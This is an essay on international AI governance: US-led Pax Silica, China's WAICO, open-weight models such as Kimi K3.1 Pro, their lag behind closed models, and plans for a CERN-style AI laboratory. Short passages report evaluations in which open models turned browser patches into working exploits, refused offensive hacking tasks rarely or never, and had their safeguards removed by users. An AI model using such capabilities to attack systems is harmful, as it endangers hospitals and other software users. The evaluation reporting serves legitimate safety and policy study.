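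The ten agreed on what they want to protect. Their definition of *sensitive technologies* includes software, materials, components and know-how whose transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. *Critical infrastructure* includes energy, transport, communications networks and digital platforms. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) lists the subjects of five working groups:

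- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in strategic industries
- the security of supply chains
- secure hubs for investment and supply
- the resilience of technological infrastructure

The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. Radar Digital notes that it imposes no tariffs or trade bans, and that members would have to decide on any such measures later. *Ahead of QUAD* (The Hitavada, 2026) reported that the State Department called it "a working partnership with a common baseline and a path to act on it".

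Shared definitions could still have a large effect on outsiders. A country that cannot buy a component from the United States can often buy something similar from Japan or South Korea. If all ten governments come to treat the component as sensitive, they may all refuse that country for the same reason, and none of them has a duty to hear its objections.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China offered to provide training, form research partnerships and share open models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. The proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed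 an agreement to establish the organisation.

Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is meant to be a formal international body. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is not part of the United Nations, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

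President Xi Jinping told the conference that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo by one country. He warned of "new historical injustices" and said China would help developing countries gain fair access to *capacity building*, which usually means training, advice and technical help. DW also reported plans to work with regional bodies in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The conference also produced an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and a plan on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

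### The members by regime type

Pax Silica had 26 member states in early December 2026, not counting the European Union. WAICO's founders include China and the five other states that China's foreign ministry named: Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The other 18 founders are ten African and eight Asian states.

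Freedom House, an American research organisation, scores countries on political rights and civil liberties and sorts them into three groups. The table uses the ratings from its 2025 *Freedom in the World* report.

| Freedom House rating | Pax Silica, 26 states | WAICO, 11 of 29 founders |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Portugal, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil |
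| Partly Free | El Salvador, India, Paraguay, Philippines, Singapore | Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia |
| Not Free | Kazakhstan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Belarus, China, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Laos, Russia, Venezuela |

Freedom House rates 18 of Pax Silica's 26 states (69%) Free, but only one of the 11 WAICO founders in the table. The other 18 founders may well be freer on average than these 11. Even if all of them were Free, however, WAICO's share would be 19 of 29 (66%), still below Pax Silica's, and most African and Asian states are not Free.

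Pax Silica is therefore the more democratic group, though the members that cooperate most closely are a little less democratic than the rest. Of the ten states that signed in San Francisco, six are Free, two are Partly Free, and Qatar and the UAE are Not Free.

Many people live in countries that belong to neither group. Pax Silica has no African members, so at least 44 of Africa's 54 states belonged to neither when the World AI Cooperation Organization's 29 founders signed in Shanghai. Outside Africa and Asia, large countries in neither group include Mexico, Colombia and Ukraine. Canada has only observer status in Pax Silica.

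### What explains who is in

Regime type does not explain Pax Silica's membership very well. The United States admitted two Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan, while democracies such as New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay are not members. The founding declaration contains no grounds for refusing an autocracy.

Alliances with the United States explain about half of Pax Silica's membership. Of the 25 members other than the United States, nine belong to NATO and four (Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines) have Pacific defence treaties with the United States. India and Singapore have no such treaty, and Kazakhstan belongs to a military alliance led by Russia.

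A state's place in the supply chain is a better guide, especially to the early members. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, observed that most of the first signatories control something that AI companies cannot easily buy elsewhere. For example, Japan supplies chemicals and optics, and Australia has critical minerals. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* adds that two Japanese companies make about half of the silicon wafers used in advanced electronics. The Netherlands, which joined later, has the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Gulf states have money and energy, Chile has copper and lithium, and Panama has its canal.

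This explanation does not fully account for Brazil, which has some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths and which Freedom House rates Free, yet which joined China's organisation and not Pax Silica. El Salvador is a member of Pax Silica despite its small part in chip production, probably more because its president, Nayib Bukele, is close to the Trump administration. A useful supplier therefore has a good chance of joining, but it must also want a closer relationship with Washington, and a government already close to Washington may not need to supply much.

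CEPA criticised the criteria for joining Pax Silica as unclear, and they still are. A state that Washington turned down would have no published standard to meet, just as the countries whose AI chip imports the Diffusion Rule capped had none.

WAICO's founders play less similar roles in the supply chain. Several are close partners of China or under American sanctions, while Brazil and Indonesia are large democracies that deal with both China and the United States. But most of the founders lack frontier compute, and China aims its offers at countries that lack it.

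### What membership confers

Pax Silica gives its members no right to buy chips. Singapore was a founder and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Four days later, the new American chip export rule made it one of the five countries that need licences. The UAE negotiated its easier access separately. WAICO's members probably can't expect many chips either, since China's own companies are short of compute.

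The June order on Anthropic's models applied to Britain, although Britain had been a member of Pax Silica for six months. The promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology was evidently too weak to protect them in an emergency. China's offer to share models is easier to rely on where the weights are open, because hosted Chinese models carry the same risk of being cut off as hosted American ones. In August, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

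The United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance at the June summit, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). It also announced the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University, and Pax Pass, a system for checking valuable cargo and moving it faster, which will start in Panama. Later plans include a $250 million fund, although Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questioned how the government would finance and oversee it. Even that fund would equal only about 2.5% of the value of the single 100-megawatt data centre in Carnegie's model.

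Pax Silica's members have so far been consulted but have had no votes. The working groups may give the ten San Francisco signatories regular influence over definitions and priorities, which is more than the December 2025 declaration gave anyone. The other members would then have to either adopt rules they did not help write or stay outside them.

WAICO could offer more formal equality. Intergovernmental organisations usually have an assembly in which every member state has one vote or can block a consensus. If WAICO followed this pattern, Laos would have as much formal say as China over the organisation's budget and programmes, but no vote over how Chinese companies use their chips or price their models. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, members might share the management of WAICO while remaining authorized users of the technology.

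### An exclusive circle or a channel for influence

China's main objection to Pax Silica is that it divides the world. 金融界 reported that the day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and rejected drawing ideological lines and forming small, closed groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the state newspaper 科技日报, accused the ten signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain.

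This is clear enough as evidence of China's position, but it is only half right about Pax Silica, because a group that includes India, Qatar, Sweden and Kazakhstan follows no ideological line. The group does exclude China, and its members want to rely less on Chinese suppliers and keep sensitive technology from unapproved users. China is also inconsistent in applying its own principle that AI is the common wealth of humanity. If it were, foreigners would have some claim on Chinese models and chips, and Beijing could not consider closing off the models whenever it suited.

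European critics worry more about the balance of power among the members. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe bargains badly because it lacks a common industrial policy for chips, and that American strategists find a divided Europe easier to manage. The Commission's signature partly answers this concern by giving the EU its own place, but European governments still joined separately and at different times. CEPA doubted that an administration committed to "America First" could build an alliance in which everyone gains.

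Helberg answers complaints about vagueness by calling Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". That is a fair defence of a cargo scheme or a training school, which do not need an assembly. It is less convincing for shared rules on sensitive technology, because they bind companies and affect buyers who take no part in discussing them.

Even in a member state, people may object to what their government has accepted. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Filipino voters can vote against the politicians who agreed to it. But their government was not among the ten that signed the San Francisco pact, and one of the pact's five working groups is to deal with secure hubs.

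Critics usually object that WAICO spreads Chinese influence. China proposed it, hosts it and will supply much of what it offers. If a country's officials train on Chinese systems and its ministries adopt Chinese technical standards, changing supplier later will be expensive, which would benefit China even without extra votes in the organization.

The state broadcaster CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026) instead presents WAICO as an answer to calls from the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. That is Beijing's account, but the founders also had their own reasons to sign. The Diffusion Rule had capped Brazil's and Indonesia's access to advanced chips, and neither country had a seat in any group that made decisions about frontier chips. Hosting an organisation also does not mean controlling it, as the United States has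 found with the United Nations in New York. A better test of China's control will be whether WAICO's members can change a programme that China wants, or criticise Chinese exports of surveillance technology, without losing their training places.

### Kazakhstan and the demand to choose

Kazakhstan has tried to avoid depending on either group. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* identifies it as the only state to have joined both. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a British defence institute, explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

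This is a sensible strategy for a country with little compute. It can compare offers and turn to another supplier if one cuts it off. Neither club gives Kazakhstan a vote on frontier models, but having a second supplier may be worth more than a consultative seat.

In August 2026 the US State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI opportunity declaration. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the letter warned them they could not also join China's framework. According to ChinaTechNews, an American official argued that a country could not be a credible partner in one group while taking part in its rival. China replied that making countries take sides would hold back progress and serve nobody's interests.

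The American argument has some force for the working groups, because a group that discusses how smugglers evade controls cannot safely include a government that might pass the discussion on to Beijing. It has much less force for the AI opportunity declaration, whose signatories receive no secrets or restricted technology by signing. Joining WAICO is not evidence that a country has diverted chips. Inspections and re-export controls would address diversion directly and leave Kazakhstan free to take Chinese training as well.

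The letter would also give Pax Silica its first clear rule for excluding countries. The rule would be based on loyalty, so it would exclude a democracy that joined WAICO but not an autocracy that stayed out.

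## Openly released model weights

Kazakhstan joined two rival clubs to avoid depending on a single supplier. A country can also reduce its dependence by downloading a model, which requires no membership. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to run independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the most capable open model a month later. Downloaders didn't have to apply to anyone, and the American control on model weights had never covered published ones.

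### What comes with the download

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July. The K3 licence is free and lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model. However, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months, and products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. Neither rule applies to internal use, so a ministry could run K3 for its own work indefinitely.

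A downloaded copy also protects its user from later decisions by the developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that in August DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, raised the price of output from its hosted service to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level. Anyone running DeepSeek's weights on their own machines could avoid the increase, and could also keep their data on site.

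The download doesn't include the training data. NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 on its own platform, lists the size, collection and labelling of the data as undisclosed. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A university can train K3 further, but without the data it can't fully check what went into the model or rebuild it from scratch. It also has no say over what Moonshot trains next, and it has to find its own chips.

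### Serving Kimi K3.1 Pro to a university

Software is the easy part of running an openly released model. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced that vLLM, a free program for serving models, supported K3 on the day its weights came out.

Getting the hardware is harder, because the weights take up 1.56 terabytes and have to stay in the chips' memory while the model runs. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), by the cloud company Hyperstack, gives the recommended minimum as one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, or 16 of the slightly older B200s. Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 H100s instead, at $64 an hour. Setup took 52 minutes and cost about $55, so a university could try the model very cheaply. But this system produced only about six tokens (pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word) a second for a single user.

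A campus service would need something closer to 16 B200s. Lambda, another cloud company, tested K3 on such a system with 32 requests at a time. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, roughly a 6,000-word document and a 1,500-word answer. The system generated 298 tokens a second in total, or about nine per user, which is a comfortable reading speed. Spheron rents out eight B200s from $41.76 an hour, so 16 would cost $83.52. K3.1 Pro's weights are the same size as K3's, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), so its costs should be similar:

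- Answers per hour: 298 × 3,600 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 524
- Cost per answer: $83.52 ÷ 524 ≈ 16 cents
- Cost per year, running continuously: $83.52 × 8,760 ≈ $732,000

Moonshot's hosted service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. At those prices, the same answer, with 8,192 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens, costs about 3.7 cents. The university would pay more than four times as much to run the model on its own machines, even if they were never idle.

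Large operators process many more tokens per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip, whereas Lambda's system processed about 93, counting input and output. The comparison is rough, because SemiAnalysis used newer chips and a coding workload, but it helps explain why hosted access is cheaper. At Lambda's rate, a national service for 10,000 simultaneous users would need about 5,000 B200s.

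Renting chips also leaves an institution dependent on a provider, and buying them may require permission. A Brazilian ministry can download K3.1 Pro freely, but since November its supplier has needed an American licence to ship it the chips to run the model. An institution with less money can choose a smaller model. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below.

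### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. To compare models from different years, it uses a single scale, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model.

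Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model in October on its index of cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag in July, using an older model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on a set of 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as a closed model released four months earlier.

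| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4–7 months |

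The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag behind the best existing models is therefore probably longer than the table shows, but is still likely to be months rather than years.

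### What exclusion buys

A government that bars foreigners from a closed model delays them until somebody releases the weights of an equivalent one. Fable 5, one of the two models in the Commerce Department's June order, came out on 9 June. K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score, was available to download 148 days later. Even a permanent ban would have kept foreigners from a model of that general ability for less than five months, provided they had the chips to run K3.1 Pro.

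The department was worried about hacking, where open models lag further behind closed ones. If Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months held for Fable 5, an equally capable open model would arrive between early December and early January. AISI warns against assuming this, because its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April.

The delay is very valuable if people use it to remove the danger. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare, which was also the purpose of Project Glasswing. But a security fix helps only after users install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A government gains very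 little by withholding a model for six months if its hospitals take a year to update their software.

Exclusion is harder to justify on these grounds when the aim is a lasting economic or military lead. The excluded country keeps receiving models that are a few months old, so the leader has to stay ahead and turn each short advantage into a lasting one, perhaps by using its best models to build the next ones. Withholding chips would still slow the excluded country down.

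The delay also depends on companies that the excluding government may not control. Even if the United States restricted every American model, the delay could shrink because a company in Beijing had published its model's weights.

### Who decides on release

The developers decide who may govern openly released model weights, and most of the important developers are Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, is the best American alternative.

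Moonshot set its own release date for K3.1 Pro in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company also removed hacking material from the training data before publishing the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both companies were careful, but nobody outside them had a vote on whether Z.ai's two-week delay was long enough.

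Their reasons for publishing are partly commercial and could change. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets the model spread on other organisations' machines. A company with enough chips of its own would have less reason to publish them.

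Governments can also intervene. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, reported in July that both China and the United States were tightening control over frontier models, and according to an August report, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access. Chinese companies have continued to release open weights since then, including K3.1 Pro in November, but the reports are still a warning to countries that have built their plans on Chinese models.

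If Beijing forbade further releases, a university could keep running K3.1 Pro as long as it had suitable chips. But the best score for a closed model on Raschka's scale rose by more than 30 points between June and November, so a model nobody was improving would soon be outdated.

### The dispute over release

One security argument against releasing model weights is that release is permanent. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban accounts or improve safeguards for everyone, and that users can remove the existing safeguards. Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

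Supporters of release can reply that the danger has sometimes looked worse than it was. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers tried K3 on 41 hacking tasks in July. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. The tests were good evidence about K3, but by October GLM-5.3 was producing working Firefox attacks. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues that found little evidence that open weights added much to the most commonly cited risks. That finding is now old enough to need checking against current models.

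Another reply, made by Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is that restriction has become pointless because open models are close enough to the frontier. He is probably right over a period of years, but over six months a restriction can still protect people whose software suppliers use the time well.

Removing dangerous skills before release would be a good compromise if it worked. On Moonshot's own test of writing attacks, K3.1 Pro's score fell from 90.5% to 81.0% after the company removed the hacking data. This is a fairly small drop, and a skilled user might be able to train some of the lost ability back in.

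The argument for releasing weights is that people can use them without asking permission. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A foreign user who lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June could not have lost a downloaded model in the same way. For such users, open weights are a more dependable remedy for exclusion than an ally's promise of access.

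Krywko reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, called a world dominated by open ones "a dystopian hellscape". A more practical worry is who would pay to train the next model if everyone could have the last one free. Moonshot's licence partly addresses this by requiring large resellers to negotiate.

The security argument for withholding weights is strongest when a model is unusually good at hacking and defenders have not had time to prepare. It is much weaker for a model whose abilities have been widely available for a year. A rule that based the waiting period before release on tested abilities would handle both cases better than a general ban, but Chinese and American developers would both have to follow it.

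### Why open weights are not yet a commons

Published weights don't meet Garrido-Merchán's definition of a commons, because their users don't make decisions about them collectively. They provide only *open access*, in which anyone may take a resource. K3's users don't form a community with members, and they can't amend the licence or inspect the data behind the model. The weights would fail most of Ostrom's tests for a lasting commons, including whether users can take part in changing the rules. Garrido-Merchán draws on work by Widder and colleagues, who argue that this kind of openness leaves power as concentrated as before, because people receive the model but can't produce another or contest how the developer made it.

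A supporter of open weights could argue that users don't need a vote when they can copy a model and change it as they like. This argument works for a hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own records, but not for a country that wants the next model to handle its language better from the start, which would require training data and a very large cluster.

Garrido-Merchán gives BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022, as an example of something closer to a commons. BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, built it on a public supercomputer and published the weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. The licence is in some ways stricter than Moonshot's, but the people who built BLOOM helped govern it. BLOOM's weights consist of 176 billion numbers, called parameters, about a sixteenth as many as K3's 2.8 trillion. To govern a frontier model in the same way,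 a community would need a share of frontier compute.

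## Proposals for a jointly owned public AI laboratory

Few countries outside the United States and China could afford a frontier AI cluster alone, but several might buy one together. European physicists faced a similar problem after the Second World War, when no single European country could match American or Soviet research. Twelve states responded by founding CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Several groups of researchers now want governments to do the same for AI, and most cite CERN as a precedent.

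### CERN's members and their votes

CERN belongs to its member states, which numbered 25 in February 2026, according to Cernipedia's *CERN Member States*. Most are in the European Union, and the others include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Israel and Serbia. Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council, which sets policy, approves research programmes and appoints the Director-General.

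Every CERN member state has one vote, however much it pays. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds. Contributions depend on national income. In CERN's scale for 2026, Germany pays 20.4% of the members' contributions and Estonia 0.17%, so Germany pays about 120 times as much for the same vote. Beyond a basic minimum, members can choose which programmes to join. They pay only for the programmes they join, and usually vote only on those. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

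All existing members must agree to admit a new one, so a single state can block an applicant. The new member also pays a special contribution towards equipment already built, which reduces the other members' bills.

Since 2010, countries outside Europe have been able to apply to join CERN. Many choose associate membership, which costs less and brings fewer benefits. Associates may attend Council meetings, except closed sessions, but cannot vote. Brazil, India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine are associates, and CERN (2026) announced that Chile had become one in April. The United States and Japan are observers, who may attend open sessions. Russia was an observer until the Council suspended it in March 2022. CERN also works with non-members such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

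In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the members together are proprietors. Associates are closer to authorized users, although they can hear most of the discussion and speak in it.

CERN can be this open partly because of what it produces. Its convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so even countries that never join can read them.

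### A European laboratory with two tiers of members

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed plan for an AI equivalent of CERN. It proposes a laboratory that would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and eventually build some of the world's most advanced models. At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to basic research, such as studying what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

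The founders would be EU states, the other members of the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and trusted research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. If all of them joined, there would be 33 founders. Other countries could join later as full or partial members. Full members would pay much more, vote, and have access to the laboratory's most sensitive models. Partial members could use the laboratory's cloud-based products and take part in non-sensitive research.

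A board of national representatives would decide strategy and appoint a director to run the laboratory from day to day. Votes could depend partly on investment, unlike at CERN. Petropoulos and colleagues leave the formula open, but it could greatly affect each country's influence. For example, if CERN's 25 members distributed half of the votes equally and half by their 2026 contributions, Germany would have about 12% of the votes and Estonia about 2%, a ratio of six to one. Weighting by contribution alone would make the ratio about 120 to one.

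Decisions on expansion could require a large majority of all full members and a large majority of the founders. This would let the founders protect the laboratory's mission, but countries that joined later would never have quite as much power. Petropoulos and colleagues also want clear procedures, which they note many international bodies lack, for suspending or expelling a member that passed on technology without permission.

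### A company owned by middle powers

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the plan, arguing that a research consortium would produce 20 research agendas and no product that people wanted. It favors the example of Airbus. France and Germany created the company because their separate aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing, and Britain and Spain joined later.

Tan and colleagues propose a Public AI Company that would bring together Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and other middle powers. Each country would take part through a national entity, which might be a company such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. The entities would share computing power and jointly carry out *pre-training*, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from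 a very large body of data. Each entity would then adapt the result to its own language and needs (*post-training*), run it in local data centres and own the finished model. Tan and colleagues compare the entities to national airlines, which fly the same aircraft under different flags.

The company would start with a few laboratories, and its leaders would make commercial decisions without waiting for political approval. No country would be guaranteed a permanent share of the work. Tan and colleagues leave the legal structure open, with options ranging from a merger to a cooperative. This flexibility is sensible at the start, but it postpones deciding what a small partner could do if the larger ones wanted a different model.

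### A partnership of "bridge powers"

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, takes a position between the other two. It proposes a partnership of *AI bridge powers*, countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few central sites and also use computers in several member countries.

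The economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, whereas the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the plan, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of training, and each can then run the model as much as it needs.

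Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and those that contribute more might get more access to the models. States would oversee the partnership and appoint managers with enough freedom to act quickly. The founders would decide the remaining terms, including whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

| | *Building CERN for AI* | *Airbus for AI* | Oxford blueprint |
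|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | European states and trusted partners first; others later, in two tiers | Middle powers with a capable company or laboratory | Countries with substantial AI capacity, other than the United States and China |
| Who votes | Full members, partly by investment | Left open | Left open; states oversee the managers |
| Who may hold the weights | Anyone, licensed firms or only the laboratory, depending on the danger | Each national entity, for its own finished model | Founders decide; licensing assumed |
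| Who gets compute | The laboratory's programmes; others can rent spare capacity | Members pool it for pre-training and run models locally | Members pool it for training; access may depend on contribution |
| What non-members receive | Published models, and places in some programmes | A service they can buy | Possible research partnerships |
| Budget | €30–35 billion over three years | No total; about $150,000 of computing for a pilot | No total; a leading cluster may cost about $21 billion in 2028 |

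### Admission by capacity

All three plans would increase the number of governments with a say over advanced AI. Belfield expected the United States to make the decisions in his allied partnership, but no single member would obviously dominate any of these three. The new seats would still go mostly to rich countries. A bridge power must already have AI capacity, and an entity in the Airbus plan must be at the frontier in at least one part of the technology. Most African countries would fail these tests of contribution and competence.

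Regime type matters less. Abecassis and colleagues appeal to democratic values, but their definition of a bridge power doesn't mention elections. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that membership rules could cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. Those rules would be awkward for the founders because Hungary would qualify through its EU membership, although Freedom House rated it only Partly Free in 2025. Chile, which Freedom House rates Free, would have to apply later. A fair rule would hold founders and applicants to the same standard.

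Only the European plan covers outsiders in much detail. Universities and companies from non-member countries could join particular programmes under security rules, and anyone could download the models that the laboratory published. These are rights of access, which the laboratory could stop offering. CERN's associates can at least attend the Council's discussions of most of its business. An AI laboratory could copy that arrangement cheaply by admitting poorer countries as associates for a small fee, with access to its published research and a right to comment on its plans.

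### EuroHPC and the AI gigafactories

Europe already shares supercomputers through a public body called the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The EU and participating states pay for the machines together and weight some of their votes by contribution. EuroHPC's largest operational machine in late 2025 was JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 AI chips.

A 2021 EU regulation allows countries outside the Union to become participating states in EuroHPC only if they are associated with at least one of three EU funding programmes: Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme or the Connecting Europe Facility. An associated country can join only activities under the programmes it belongs to. The United Kingdom joined EuroHPC this way in 2024. Association usually costs money. Canada, for example, contributed €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe.

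Funders receive computing time broadly in proportion to what they pay. If the EU pays half the cost of a large machine, it receives half the time, and the states that paid the rest divide the remainder. The EU offers its share to users in member states and associated countries, mainly for publicly funded research and innovation. The 2021 regulation limited commercial use to a fifth of that share. A researcher in Tallinn can therefore apply for time on a machine in Germany even if Estonia paid nothing towards it, while a researcher in Nairobi generally cannot.

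These rules are much clearer than anything in the Airbus or Oxford plans, and they show that states can agree on how to divide a cluster. But EuroHPC shares only computing power. Its users train their own models, which the states don't jointly own or govern.

The machines are also small by the standards of frontier AI. The EU's *AI factories* combine supercomputers with services for researchers and new companies. The Centre for Future Generations reported in early 2025 that computing investment in each factory was capped at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At the time, private developers were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

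The planned *AI gigafactories* would be much larger. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, by 2027. If each chip were 2.3 times as fast as an H100, like Google's TPUv7, 100,000 chips at each of the five sites would provide:

- 5 × 100,000 × 2.3 = 1,150,000 H100-equivalents

Anthropic alone used about 1.2 million at the end of 2025. The gigafactories would also serve many users, so a joint laboratory could count on only part of their capacity unless governments reserved it.

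European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promoted a CERN for AI, and the Commission has described the gigafactories as something similar. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of a European confederation of AI laboratories, reject the comparison. They attribute CERN's success to a treaty, long-term public funding, independence from the Commission and from industry, a governing body that includes scientists as well as politicians, a single main site, and researchers who return home with what they have learned. Neither a set of supercomputers nor a collection of research grants meets their criteria. They are right about the institutional difference, though Hoos also co-wrote the Oxford blueprint and so has a stake in an alternative.

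### Publishing results and guarding weights

CERN's openness is the hardest part of its design for an AI laboratory to copy. Other laboratories can use CERN's published particle measurements without harming anyone, whereas published model weights may help someone attack a hospital's computers, and nobody can recall them.

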